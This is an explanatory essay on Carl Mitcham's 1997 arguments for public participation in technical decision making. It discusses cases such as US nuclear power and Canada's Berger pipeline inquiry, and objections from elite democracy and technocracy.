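# Carl Mitcham on justifying public participation in technical decision making

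## Mitcham's 1997 essay and the question it asks

Carl Mitcham (born 1941) is an American philosopher of technology and engineering. He is professor emeritus at the Colorado School of Mines, an engineering university, and a visiting professor at Renmin University of China. He helped found the Society for Philosophy and Technology in 1976, and his best-known book is *Thinking through Technology: The Path between Engineering and Philosophy* (1994). He has spent much of his career explaining engineers and philosophers to each other.

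In 1997 Mitcham published a short essay, "Justifying Public Participation in Technical Decision Making", in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (pages 40–46). The IEEE is the main professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, so he was writing for people who make technical decisions and might not see why they should share them. He sets out eight arguments for public participation and weighs them against the case for leaving technical decisions to elected representatives and the experts they appoint.

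A technical decision here is a choice about a technology's design, adoption, siting or regulation that societies usually leave to engineers, scientists or specialised officials. Mitcham asks why people who lack the relevant knowledge should share in it. Airlines don't ask passengers how thick a wing spar should be, for example, and most engineers would think it dangerous to do so. The burden of proof seems to lie with those who want to include the public, and Mitcham accepts it by putting "Justifying" in his title.

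The size of the burden depends on which knowledge counts as relevant. Brian Martin (1999), in *Technology and public participation*, argues that the technical details are seldom the crucial issue. A person can have a sensible view on where to put an airport without knowing how a jet engine works, and a jet pilot has no special authority on whether public money should go to planes, trains or bicycles. This argument is convincing for siting and spending, but less so for a question like whether a buried pipe will buckle in frozen ground, where an untrained opinion is worth little. Many decisions involve both kinds of question, and the two are hard to separate.

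### What "participation" can mean

Lay participation means people without specialist training taking part in a technical decision, by any route from hearings to votes. The Spanish philosopher José Antonio López Cerezo (2007), in *Democracia en la frontera*, notes that people who call for "democratising science" may want better scientific education for citizens, research that serves social needs, or a say for citizens in policy. Mitcham's essay is about the third. The first two don't count as lay participation, because a government could do them without asking anybody's opinion.

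Even then, the word covers at least three different things.

In the weakest form of participation, the public is only heard. Officials hold a hearing, run an opinion poll or publish a plan for comment, and then decide as they see fit. Martin's example is a freeway through a neighbourhood. The planners may consult the residents about the route, but not about whether the city needs the freeway at all. Sherry Arnstein's much-cited 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, classes consultation as a form of tokenism. That seems harsh as a general rule, since officials sometimes change their minds, though nothing obliges them to.

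Being represented means that somebody with a place in the decision acts on your behalf. Elections are the usual method, but they are imprecise for this purpose because, as Martin points out, people vote for a person or a party, not for a policy on a particular road. An interest group can also represent people through a seat on a panel. Representation and participation can also work together. The political theorist Mark Brown argues in *Can Technologies Represent Their Publics* that political representation depends on many forms of public participation, which carry opinion from civil society to the places where decisions happen.

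Deciding is the strongest form of participation. In a referendum, the voters' choice can settle the matter, and they may well go against the experts, as Martin says Americans often did in hundreds of local referendums on adding fluoride to drinking water. In the full version, called thick participation, citizens deliberate and decide themselves rather than only electing those who decide. This closely resembles what the political theorist Benjamin Barber called "strong" democracy, in contrast to the "thin" kind that consists of competitive elections.

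Keeping these apart helps when reading Mitcham, because an argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for another. For example, people who live beside a chemical plant may know things about it that its designers don't, which is a good reason to listen to them but doesn't by itself justify giving them a veto.

### "No innovation without representation"

The slogan most closely tied to this debate adapts the American colonists' complaint about taxation. The philosopher Steven Goldman used it as the title of a 1992 essay, "No Innovation Without Representation: Technological Action in a Democratic Society". Like a tax, a new technology can burden people who never agreed to it. Goldman asks that the public's views be heard before anyone makes a drastic decision, but he does not ask the public to become experts in science or engineering.

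Langdon Winner, a political theorist who has written about technology since the 1970s, is stricter about timing. He argues that the groups a technological change is likely to affect should be represented early, while people are still defining what the technology will be. In a later paper, *Design as an Arena of Choice*, Winner (2002) explains what is at stake at this stage. People say "this is where the technology is headed", as if nobody were choosing its direction. Looking at design reveals those choices and raises the question of who stands to gain and who to lose.

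Late participation is mostly protest. Martin observes that many people learn of a technology only when someone is about to install it, when they can resist it or put up with it but can hardly reshape it. Sometimes resistance is enough. Planners once expected 500 supersonic airliners, but only a few Concordes were built. Martin credits this to popular opposition, though running costs surely contributed too. Winner's demand is also difficult to meet, because it is often unclear whom a technology will affect while it is still taking shape, and the groups who should take part may not yet recognize themselves as groups.

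In *Democracy and Technology*, Richard Sclove (1995) wants the public active in every phase of technological development, from research to assessment and policy. He objects that many of the most important choices now come about through what he calls "a covert politics" inside corporate headquarters and government bureaus (Elon University reproduces the passage from a review). But he does not want a public vote every time somebody buys a fork or sells a pencil sharpener. He is concerned with technologies that have large effects on how a society is organised, and is content to leave alone those that people already live with peaceably. This limit is surely right, and practically unavoidable, since nobody has time to study all of energy, transport, medicine and defence, though someone still has to decide which technologies call for public participation.

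### American nuclear power

Goldman's example of innovation without representation is commercial nuclear power in the United States. He attributes the industry to federal policy choices rather than to engineering considerations or demand from electricity companies.

The history largely supports him. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62* recounts that a 1946 law gave the government a virtual monopoly of atomic technology, with weapons and secrecy as the priorities. In 1954 Congress made the growth of a private nuclear industry an urgent national goal. Three years later the Price–Anderson Act capped liability payouts for accidents. AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026), a paper from a free-market institute, calls the result a government-enabled industry. It adds that state regulation of electricity prices worked as a kind of insurance policy for utilities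 that committed to an experimental technology.

The US Department of Energy, which does not share the institute's free-market leaning, agrees on the main point. Its *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) says the Atomic Energy Commission designed its reactor demonstration programme to create a market for nuclear power. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* reports that for seven years the only orders for sizeable plants came from overseas, and that most American utilities would buy reactors only with financial incentives. General Electric provided such an incentive by offering complete plants at a fixed price, expecting to lose a great deal of money on them. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a 650-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek.

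Still, Goldman's account is a bit too simple. The Department of Energy also credits fast-growing demand for electricity, which favoured large power stations of every kind, and the fixed-price offers, which were a commercial gamble by General Electric and its rival Westinghouse. Neither point overturns his thesis, because the demand didn't have to be met with reactors, and the manufacturers were gambling on a market that the government had set out to create. But it is closer to the evidence to say that federal policy started the reactor market and companies then took large risks on it than to credit federal policy alone.

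The case matters for lay participation because, if engineering necessity did not settle the matter, there was a political choice to make. The choice was significant, since nuclear plants now supply 19 percent of American electricity. It is less obvious that nobody represented the public, because voters had elected the Congress that passed the 1954 law. The slogan condemns what happened only if "representation" means more than having a member of Congress, and Mitcham has to show how much more.

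### The Berger inquiry

In Canada in the 1970s, by contrast, the government consulted the people affected before construction began. After the discovery of large oil and gas reserves at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, in 1968, two groups of companies proposed pipelines to carry northern gas south. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Berger Commission* describes the larger scheme, by Canadian Arctic Gas, as 3,860 kilometres long and the biggest private construction investment ever proposed. The pipeline would have crossed the northern Yukon and run up the Mackenzie River valley to Alberta, through the homelands of the Dene, Inuit and Métis.

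In March 1974 the federal government appointed Thomas Berger, a judge of the Supreme Court of British Columbia, to hold an inquiry. He was already known for representing the Nisga'a people, as a lawyer, in the case that led Canadian law to recognise Aboriginal title to land. Under the government's order, which Berger (1977) reprints in *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland*, he was to advise only on the terms and conditions the government should attach to any pipeline right-of-way, given the social, environmental and economic effects, and not on whether to build a pipeline.

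Berger ran two sets of hearings. At the formal hearings in Yellowknife, he heard 300 experts, whom the parties could cross-examine. For the community hearings, he went to all 35 communities in the region and listened to almost a thousand northerners in their own languages, with interpreters translating into English as they spoke. He also held hearings in ten southern cities. The government paid for Indigenous organisations, environmental groups, northern municipalities and northern businesses to take part, so that they could afford lawyers as the oil companies could. The formal hearings still produced nearly four times as many pages of transcript as the community hearings (32,353 against 8,438).

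Berger's reason for going to the villages illustrates the difference between being heard and being represented. Northerners already had representatives, who disagreed with one another. The Territorial Council claimed to speak for everyone and supported the pipeline. The region's member of Parliament opposed it. The Indigenous organisations opposed any pipeline built before their land claims were settled, but their critics alleged that the leaders did not reflect what ordinary people thought. Berger decided to let northerners "speak for themselves", and he reported nearly unanimous opposition in the villages.

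The experts' evidence mattered too. Both companies planned to bury their pipe and chill the gas to avoid thawing the permafrost. Where the ground was not frozen, the cold pipe would freeze it, and the swelling soil could damage the pipe. Berger found that the companies kept changing their solution, and he thought it unreasonable for Canada to give unqualified approval until they had a convincing one. He sided with the villagers on the economy. Hunting, fishing and trapping brought in far more than southerners had assumed, and a pipeline that needed only about 250 people to run would not replace them.

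In his April 1977 report, Berger recommended that no pipeline ever cross the northern Yukon, where it would threaten the calving grounds of a herd of at least 110,000 caribou. He concluded that a pipeline along the Mackenzie Valley was environmentally feasible, but that Canada should postpone it for ten years so that the government and the Indigenous peoples could settle the land claims. He said that several of his objections seemed not to apply to a route along the Alaska Highway, but that he could not endorse it because nobody had yet assessed its social and economic effects and the land claims there were also unsettled. Some retellings incorrectly say that he moved the pipeline to follow existing highways.

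The northerners had an unusually good hearing at the Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry, but the cabinet kept the decision. In one transcript, a community audience is told that the Government of Canada, "elected to make these decisions", would have the inquiry's report when it decided.

The government accepted the ten-year ban. It is harder to say how much the hearings themselves changed, because oil and gas prices then fell and, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, the companies shelved both proposals amid the decline. The hearings' effect on procedure is clearer. In IsumaTV's *The Immediate and Lasting Impact of the Inquiry*, the political scientist Frances Abele says that later environmental assessments in Canada adopted many of Berger's innovations, including hearings in the communities, interpretation and money for participants.

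The land claims took much longer than ten years. By 2000 three of the region's peoples, the Inuvialuit, Gwich'in and Sahtu, had reached agreements with the federal government, and a pipeline had strong support among the communities along the route. That fits what the Indigenous organisations had told Berger, that they opposed a pipeline without a settlement. Indigenous groups took a share in a new joint venture, the Mackenzie Gas Project, but its backers cancelled it in 2017.

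## Eight arguments for letting the public take part

Some of Mitcham's eight arguments would justify a hearing, some a vote, and one, taken strictly, a veto for everybody. This account follows an online encyclopedia's summary of his 1997 essay. The summary quotes a few of Mitcham's sentences and paraphrases the rest rather loosely, so only the quoted words are his, and the premises are reconstructions.

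In 1990 Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), proposed a widely used way of sorting such arguments. As López Cerezo restates it, an instrumental argument holds that participation prevents resistance and distrust, a normative argument that a democracy owes people a say, and a substantive argument that participation improves the decision. The reason for participation also affects who is invited. Officials with an instrumental reason will invite whoever can cause trouble, while a normative reason supports inviting everyone affected and a substantive reason supports inviting whoever knows something useful.

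### 1. Experts cannot escape public influence

Mitcham writes that "technoscientific decision making is never neutral or objective". Companies, funders and politicians put pressure on experts, who also have their own values. If some influence is unavoidable, influence that everybody can see is surely better than influence that hardly anybody can see.

The premise is mostly right, and it applies within technical work as well as around it. As López Cerezo points out, a scientist who tests whether a chemical is toxic must decide how much error to tolerate and whether to lean towards false alarms or missed dangers, which no measurement can settle. In *The Democratic Control of the Scientific Control of Politics*, the philosopher Matthew Brown bases a case for democratic control of science on the role of such value judgements in research that informs policy. He also thinks that modern political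 problems call for a good deal of technocracy, which he treats as compatible with democratic control.

But "never" is too strong, because values matter a lot in setting a safe dose and very little in calculating the load on a wing spar. Pressure from an employer is also not public influence, and a government could counter it with disclosure rules or independent reviewers instead of public participation. Openness doesn't always make thinking clearer, either. Dorothy Nelkin studied disputes over a nuclear plant in upstate New York and a new runway at Boston's Logan airport, where experts disagreed in public. According to Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), she found that people trusted the experts who supported their own position. So the argument supports a hearing, where the assumptions are published and people can challenge them, but it gives no reason for a vote.

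### 2. Without public participation nothing gets done

Mitcham writes, "Without public participation nothing will get done." Taken as written, this means that people whom officials shut out can block a project, so officials who want the project should let them in. The encyclopedia's gloss, that participation has better long-term effects, is a different claim and belongs with the argument about outcomes.

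The claim is false if taken literally, since American companies built a nuclear industry with very little public participation, but it is plausible as a tendency. Fiorino describes how local opposition stalled attempts to site hazardous waste facilities and how repeated legal challenges delayed standards for toxic chemicals.

There is some experimental support too. *The Effects of Public Participation*, a National Academies review chapter (2008), describes a study in which Joseph Arvai asked 378 people about a NASA decision to use a nuclear generator in space. Everyone got the same information about risks and benefits, but some read that the planners had relied on experts and others that public participation had counted equally. The participation group supported the decision significantly more, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. This is slightly awkward for Mitcham, because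 nobody in the study took part in the decision. Believing that others had taken part was enough to increase support, and a cynical agency could try to create that belief without really involving the public.

Participation can also obstruct decisions. UDLAP's *When public participation strengthens and weakens domestic governance* summarises a February 2026 essay for the Brookings Institution in which La Raja and Saldin favour early engagement because it clarifies choices without giving people the power to obstruct later.

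The argument's main weakness is that it supports including groups strong enough to stop a project, but gives no reason to include a poor community that would put up with it quietly. López Cerezo adds that officials who think this way concede only what they must, and sums up the result in a slogan: I take part, you take part, and others decide. He mentions a long national debate on energy in the Netherlands that had no effect on policy. People who have been through such a debate may trust the government less than if it had never consulted them.

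### 3. Experts promote their own interests

People usually justify modern technology by saying that it promotes human welfare. But experts also want funding, careers and freedom from interference, and they may put these interests ahead of everyone else's welfare when the two conflict. The public therefore needs some way to keep experts in check.

Foltz, in *Increasing Public Participation in Science and Technology Policy*, gives an example from 1998, when the science committee of the US House of Representatives had a chance to open science policy to the public and instead reaffirmed a system that leaves moral responsibility with scientists. Leading scientists supported that system in the name of scientific autonomy. Autonomy may well be good for research, but it is also convenient for the scientists who have it. This is evidence that experts guard their independence, but not that they harm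 anyone with it. Self-interest may not be their only motive either. Heather Douglas (2005), in *Inserting the Public into Science*, observes that experts tend to hold the public's opinions on technical decisions in low regard. So some probably resist participation because they expect it to lead to bad decisions.

The public also has interests of its own. Residents often want the waste site to go somewhere else, and López Cerezo mentions consumer associations with almost hereditary leaders and environmental groups with ties to business. Replacing one interested party with another is not obviously an improvement. A patient who suspects a surgeon of operating for the fee should get a second opinion. Distrust of experts is likewise a reason for checks such as access to documents, the right to question experts and money to hire rival ones, but not for the public to take over the decision.

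### 4. Those affected should have a say

Technical decisions impose burdens and risks on people, and because people ought to have a say in what affects them, they ought to have a say in these decisions, whether or not they have special knowledge. Laird (1993), in *Participatory Analysis, Democracy, and Technological Decision Making*, argues similarly that scientific and technological policy should not be exempt from the norms of democratic government.

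Many people already seem to reason this way. Rayner and Cantor, whose work Fiorino reviews, argued that people care about how fair a technology is as well as how safe it is. They want to know who consented, who will pay if something goes wrong and whether the institutions in charge deserve trust, which they can't learn from an estimate of expected deaths.

The difficulty with Mitcham's principle is the word "affected". López Cerezo includes people whom a decision affects physically, legally, economically or through their convictions. On genetic engineering, that could be the entire population. Being affected also does not always entitle someone to a say. Robert Nozick's counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is a woman with several suitors. Her choice matters greatly to the men she turns down, but she does not owe them a vote. The principle therefore needs to specify which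 effects count. A risk of physical harm is a much stronger reason to give someone a say than disappointment is.

Even then, a veto would be too much. If every community could refuse a waste site, there might be no new site, which would also affect the people living beside the leaking old one. The argument supports a hearing at which officials have to answer, and some share in the decision where the effects fall heavily on a definite group. The Berger inquiry gave northerners a hearing of this kind but no share in the decision.

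### 5. Moral autonomy

Moral autonomy means governing one's life by one's own judgment. Its opposite, heteronomy, means having others decide. Mitcham claims that "persons find their moral agency abridged" when others make the decisions that affect their lives. This objection applies even to good decisions, because a wise and benevolent planner would still be treating adults like children.

People seem to care about having control. In the research Fiorino surveys, they reacted more strongly to a hazard that outsiders imposed, such as a waste site, than to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses naturally. They reacted even more strongly if whoever imposed the hazard stood to gain.

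Getting from there to participation is harder. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes personal autonomy, the capacity to decide for oneself and pursue a course in life, from political autonomy, which is having others heed one's decisions in a political context. Mitcham's argument needs personal autonomy to require political autonomy, which is hard to defend when decisions are shared. Someone who votes against a dam and loses still lives beside a dam that other people chose. Strict autonomy would require everyone's consent, which would give each person a veto, and very little would get built.

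The strict reading is probably wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, nobody can govern herself free of influences she did not authorise, so autonomy has to be compatible with a good deal of outside constraint. The question is then how large a part in a decision is enough. In medicine the answer is easy, because one patient can refuse a treatment without stopping anyone else from having it. But a town has only one water supply, so a vote may be the closest its residents can come to consent.

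### 6. Participation leads to better outcomes

The most convincing version of this argument is about local knowledge. Judging how dangerous a pesticide is requires a toxicologist but also, as López Cerezo says, a farmer who knows how people really use it. The encyclopedia's paraphrase makes the much stronger claim that the majority will choose whatever has the best effects, which local knowledge does not support.

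Whether participation improves decisions is partly an empirical question. The fullest attempt to answer it is the National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), a review requested by three federal agencies. The panel compared more and less participatory processes, where "more" could mean more people, an earlier start, greater effort or more influence. It looked at the quality of the decision, its legitimacy in the eyes of those involved, and their capacity to take part in policy afterwards. On average, more participation went with better results on all three, but sometimes the results were worse than a less participatory process would probably have produced.

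The largest body of evidence was a set of 239 cases that Beierle and Cayford coded by method and success. They rated fewer than a quarter of the public meetings and hearings highly successful, compared with more than 90 percent of the negotiations and mediations. They warned that these more intensive processes sometimes reached consensus by leaving people out or ignoring issues, which weakens the apparently strong case for them.

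Other comparisons in the chapter also favour participation, with some odd exceptions. Langbein compared eight rules that the EPA had negotiated with interested parties to six it had made conventionally. The 152 participants she questioned rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis, but those rules attracted just as many lawsuits. Stakeholders in 20 estuaries with a participatory planning programme reported more trust and more effective policies than those in 10 estuaries without one, but they scored worse on a measure of actual cooperation.

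Most of this evidence consists of participants' opinions, and people who enjoyed a process may think more highly of its results. The National Academies panel acknowledges this "halo" problem, and also that researchers who like participation may be more likely to study it. It found few controlled experiments and very little evidence on longer-term effects. The halo effect may also contribute to the panel's finding that quality and legitimacy usually rise together. In Beierle and Cayford's cases the median correlation between different kinds of success was 0.46, but a halo effect would also produce a correlation. The best answer to the concern about bias comes from studies of global assessments of problems such as climate change and ozone depletion. The researchers came from a separate research tradition and had not set out to study participation, but they concluded that it explained much of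 the variation in how influential the assessments were, though an influential assessment can still be wrong.

The panel concluded that participation improves decisions "when done well", a phrase quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, but that in some circumstances it "has done more harm than good". Doing it well requires, among other things, an agency committed to using what it hears. The panel warned that some agencies had used participation to divert people from dissent into safer activities. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues doubt that careful design makes much difference. They cite a study by Beierle and Konisky (2000) in which the structure of the process had little effect on the quality of the output, and they attribute the problems to conflicting expectations and to how little of the result reaches policy.

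The evidence makes it likely that well-run participation helps with environmental decisions, and fairly unlikely that it generally ruins them. This justifies giving the public a serious hearing, and often negotiating with them. The studies did not compare referendums, so they provide little evidence about them.

### 7. People learn by participating

Participation may reduce public ignorance. People learn about a technology when they have a reason to, and a part in the decision gives them one. This is plausible, but in the encyclopedia's paraphrase the claim is that people become more intelligent only by participating, which is too strong because they also learn in school.

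The best support comes from deliberative polls, which James Fishkin and his collaborators developed. In these polls, a random sample of people receive balanced briefings, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. According to the National Academies chapter, participants learned facts about the issue and about politics in general, and were more likely to vote afterwards. The participants who learned the most also changed their opinions the most.

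Sweden's experience was less encouraging. In the early 1970s the government, which wanted more nuclear power, backed some 10,000 study circles on energy with about 80,000 participants, expecting that better information would reveal an underlying consensus in its favour. Fiorino recounts that the circles mainly attracted already well-educated and politically active people. Their attitudes afterwards differed only slightly from everyone else's, and a government survey suggested that many were more confused than before. Perhaps some of them had learned that the experts disagreed, which would be a kind of progress.

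The two cases suggest that recruitment and briefing matter more than participation itself. They also show that people can learn without deciding anything, since the result of a deliberative poll need not be binding. To argue from learning that people should have a vote, Mitcham would need to show that they study harder when their choice counts. That is quite likely true, but people would then have to live with the results of beginners' mistakes.

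### 8. No expert can supply the missing values

Mitcham's last argument is that modern societies lack a strong moral consensus. If everyone shared the same values, experts could simply apply them. Technical decisions still depend on values when people disagree, and expertise in reactors doesn't give anyone the authority to decide what a society should want.

Defining a problem already involves values. López Cerezo uses the example of infertility. If the problem is how to give technical help to women who cannot have children of their own, the answer is reproductive medicine. If the problem is how to help them in general, prevention is also an answer, and adoption is too if the children need not be biologically theirs. Sheila Jasanoff similarly argues that experts cannot use their conventional tools of prediction to settle who should bear a risk, how to live with ignorance, or whether to judge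 a technology by its aims as well as its consequences.

This is a strong argument for giving the public a part in choosing ends, and it fits a division of labour. Renn (1993) describes a procedure that gives separate tasks to groups with technical expertise, groups with common sense and personal experience, and groups with knowledge of social interests. Harvey Brooks, whose views Fiorino summarises, wanted lay people to represent society's values to the experts, perhaps on juries, but only on selected issues. He thought referendums unsuitable because they offer no chance to question experts or reason with them. Kristin Shrader-Frechette went further, proposing a "technology tribunal" of a few dozen to a few thousand experts and lay people, whose decision could be binding.

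The obvious objection is that the public has no consensus either. When people are divided over values, sometimes there isn't even a coherent majority. Suppose three voters must choose between expanding nuclear power, keeping it as it is and closing it down. One ranks them expand, keep, close; another keep, close, expand; and the third close, expand, keep. Two of the three prefer expanding to keeping, two prefer keeping to closing, and two prefer closing to expanding, so every option loses to another.

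Discussion can help with this. In deliberative polls, people's rankings became more consistent with one another, as though they had placed the options on a common scale, but people did not reliably come to agree. If the last voter in the example simply wants less nuclear power, and so ranks the options close, keep, expand, then keeping beats both alternatives. So deliberation may give a divided public a usable answer without consensus, though people who are outvoted will still live under other people's values.

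### If the public is wrong on the facts

Sceptics about participation usually suspect that the public will get the facts wrong. If they are right in a particular case, the public's mistakes weaken some of the eight arguments much more than others.

| Argument | Fiorino's kind | If the public is wrong on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts cannot escape influence | Mainly normative | Survives: hidden influence is still hidden |
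| Nothing gets done otherwise | Instrumental | Survives: mistaken people can still block a project |
| Experts serve themselves | Mainly substantive | Weakens: a misinformed public is easier to fool |
| Those affected should have a say | Normative | Survives |
| Moral autonomy | Normative | Survives |
| Better outcomes | Substantive | Fails |
| People learn | Fits none of them well | Survives only if taking part corrects the error |
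| No expert can supply the values | Mainly normative | Survives for ends, not for means |

The arguments from being affected and from autonomy hold even if the public lacks technical knowledge, because neither depends on what people know. A patient who misunderstands an operation still has the right to refuse it, though the doctor should try to explain it. López Cerezo makes the point in political terms when he lists the right to make our own mistakes among the central rights of a free society.

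That right is easiest to defend when the people who make the mistake are the ones who suffer the consequences. Suppose that the Americans who voted against fluoride were wrong about its dangers. They had a claim to decide about their own water, but some of the resulting tooth decay would have affected children, who had no vote, and neighbours who had voted for fluoride.

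## The case for experts and representatives, and Mitcham's own view

The 1997 essay includes a serious objection to thick participation. People who lose a vote on fluoride or a dam have to live with the result, and a small minority will lose most votes. Rule by democratic elites (elected representatives and their appointed experts, who have to answer for what they do) may therefore protect civil liberties and minority rights better. The encyclopedia's summary doesn't make clear whether Mitcham endorses this claim or only reports it. This is a guess, but he probably regards it as a strong objection rather than his own conclusion, since he gives eight arguments on the other side.

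### Rule by democratic elites

Suppose a city needs an incinerator and one district is home to a poor ethnic minority. In a citywide vote, most people would gain by putting the incinerator there, and no voter would have to give a reason. A council could make the same choice, but it would have to defend it in public and perhaps in court. Councillors also bargain over many issues at once, so a minority that cares strongly about the incinerator can offer its support on something else in return. A referendum gives every vote the same weight, however much the voter cares. Majorities do sometimes use referendums against minorities. In 2009 Swiss voters banned the building of minarets, against the advice of their government and parliament.

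The economist Joseph Schumpeter doubted that the public could form a coherent will. *The Possibility of Critical Mini-Publics* recounts his argument that people have definite preferences when they shop but vague ones about politics, because they seldom feel the consequences of their political choices directly. Competing elites can easily sway them with propaganda, and they have little reason to inform themselves. For example, one careless vote on reactor safety almost certainly changes nothing, whereas someone who buys a bad car has to drive it.

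Many people may not want to participate, either. López Cerezo cites a 2004 Spanish survey in which respondents strongly disagreed that citizens should have a bigger role in decisions about science and technology, though he suspects confusing wording exaggerated the result.

Some of these criticisms apply equally to elections. Propaganda that misleads voters about fluoride can also mislead them about candidates. Schumpeter could answer that choosing between two teams of politicians is easier than choosing a policy. That is true, but politicians can be pressured too. In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Bagg discusses both the ignorance and bigotry of ordinary voters and the evidence, mostly from American political science, that rich and well-organised minorities get their way against majorities. The minority that gains most from elite rule may therefore be an industry rather than a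 vulnerable people.

The Berger inquiry is also a problem for the objection. Indigenous northerners were a tiny minority of Canadians, but the hearings gave their objections more weight than their numbers could have. The cabinet still made the decision, so the case supports adding participation to representative government rather than replacing it. This fits Mark Brown's view that representation depends on participation.

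IPSP's *Inequality as a Challenge to Democracy*, a chapter by an international panel of academics, derives both an equal say and basic civil rights from a single principle of public equality. On this view, all democratic decisions must respect those rights, so a court should strike down an unjust law whether it came from a parliament or a referendum. This is a good reply to the objection that participation as such endangers rights, though it gives the last word to judges, who are appointed experts too. The objection therefore has little force against hearings and citizens' panels, but a good deal against binding votes that no court can review.

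### The premises of technocracy

Defenders of democratic elites leave the choice of goals to politicians, while technocrats would leave that to specialists as well. López Cerezo traces the dispute to ancient Greece. In a myth that Plato has the sophist Protagoras tell, Prometheus steals fire and technical skill for human beings, but they cannot live together in cities until Zeus gives all of them a sense of shame and justice. In this account, everyone has the political skill that democracy requires. Socrates objected that virtue is a kind of knowledge, in which case the people who know most should rule.

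Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, López Cerezo reduces the modern form of technocracy to five premises:

1. Every vital human need is a problem that people can identify unambiguously.
2. Every genuine problem has exactly one correct solution.
3. A technical method can find that solution.
4. Only specialised knowledge guarantees that somebody applies the method properly.
5. All the correct solutions are compatible with one another.

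All five are close to the truth when the decision is how thick to make a wing spar. Technocracy also has an advantage in emergencies. López Cerezo cites an oil spill and mad cow disease, where regulators have to decide quickly and consulting everyone may make the decision more democratic without making it better. Technocracy's supporters add that the more society depends on science, the more it matters that people who understand science run society.

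The last premise, that the correct solutions are compatible, fails when values conflict. For example, the operator of a reservoir above a town can best prevent floods by keeping it low, so that it can absorb a storm, but can best prevent power cuts by keeping it full, so that there is always water for the turbines. Both solutions may be correct, but the operator cannot follow both.

A technocrat could reply that there is just one problem, finding the best overall balance between floods and power cuts, but it is doubtful that this problem has exactly one correct solution. Somebody has to decide how many hours without electricity are as bad as one flooded house, and that can't be worked out from hydrology. An economist could find out what people would pay to avoid each. But poor households can pay less, so this method would give their safety less weight, and whether that is acceptable is another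 question about values.

Technocracy fails as a general theory of government, but this does not by itself justify public participation. Someone who favours democratic elites can agree that values conflict, and have parliament choose between them and engineers carry out the choice. López Cerezo thinks these two jobs are harder to separate than this suggests. Scientists need political goals to decide which problems to study, and politicians need scientific knowledge to set achievable goals. He doesn't want to abolish the traditional institutions, and sees no conflict between regulation by parliaments and new forms of participation.

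### Who knows enough to take part?

Even people who accept all this may doubt that the public knows enough to help. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed a careful version of this doubt in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They count anyone with enough experience of a subject to contribute to it as an expert, with or without a degree. They call this contributory expertise and distinguish it from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with specialists without being able to do their work.

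One of Collins and Evans's main examples is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, where radioactive fallout landed after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Government scientists expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, partly because they relied on data from a different kind of soil. On many farms the restrictions lasted for years. The scientists also ignored what the farmers knew about how sheep graze on the hills. People often cite the case in favour of public participation. Collins and Evans agree that the scientists should have listened to the farmers, but because they were experts on sheep, not because they were members of the public.

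This weakens the argument that participation leads to better outcomes. If people should be included because of what they know, that supports including the farmers but not an accountant in Manchester. The best reply is that the accountant has a claim to take part even if she knows nothing about sheep, because she eats lamb and pays taxes and so has an interest in how much risk the government accepts and how much compensation it pays. Collins and Evans would leave such political questions to everyone, but these questions also come up during technical work, for instance when a scientist decides how much error to tolerate.

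Durán and Pirtle (2020), in *Epistemic Standards for Participatory Technology Assessment*, try to set a standard for forums in which a representative group of lay people assesses a technology. They borrow it from the philosopher Philip Kitcher's ideal of "well-ordered science". Kitcher imagines representatives of the whole society who have received some tutoring and respect one another's preferences. These representatives choose the goals of research, approve the means with help from experts, and decide how to share the benefits. They vote only if they cannot agree. Kitcher doesn't think any society could do this, but scientists can ask whether such a group would approve their research.

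The tutoring teaches participants how a research question came to seem important, and to whom, rather than giving them a short course in science. With Dolly, the cloned sheep, they would learn that some people hoped to improve livestock and others to understand how cells become specialised. Kitcher never says when someone has had enough tutoring, so Durán and Pirtle propose a test. Participants should understand the pros and cons presented in their material and be able to examine and explain their own opinions. Ultimately, the test counts people as informed enough if they feel able to deliberate. Durán and Pirtle applied it to 2014 forums on NASA's Asteroid Initiative, where citizens debated ways of exploring Mars. They concluded that the organisers should have explained more of the history of why people came to value Mars exploration.

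This standard is about right for choosing goals, since people can decide whether they would rather spend money on Mars or on asteroids without being able to calculate an orbit. But feeling ready is a weak test, because people who know very little about a subject often don't realise how much they are missing. Durán and Pirtle compare their forums to juries, which courts trust without examining the jurors. But jurors hear two lawyers attack each other's evidence. A forum with a single information pack has no such safeguard, and whoever writes the pack has a lot of influence. Durán and Pirtle give experts only a secondary role, but they admit that experts have to help explain how a question became significant, which gives experts a good opportunity to exaggerate its significance.

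The standard also depends on what the forum is for. Durán and Pirtle point out that elected officials hear mainly from people with a strong stake in an issue, and can learn from a forum what a broader sample of the public wants. The officials can ignore the forum's advice if it is bad. A forum whose decisions were binding would need participants who were better informed, or who could at least cross-examine experts, as the parties could in Berger's formal hearings.

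### Mitcham's work from 2000 to 2009

Mitcham's later work mostly extends or qualifies the 1997 case, but the lay public gradually becomes a smaller part of it.

The clearest extension of Mitcham's argument is *The Ethics of Engineers* (2000), which he wrote with René von Schomberg, a philosopher who has worked on science policy for the European Commission. They argue for moving from engineers' occupational responsibility to a responsibility shared with the public. An engineer's role is to do a particular job well. But traffic jams and climate change result largely from people doing their jobs well, and it would be unfair to blame any one of them. Decisions about the combined effects of their work therefore need public deliberation. In 1997 Mitcham treated participation mainly as something society owed to the public, but shared responsibility also makes it a public duty. The danger is that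 a problem such as a leaking waste site will go unfixed because no particular person is responsible for it.

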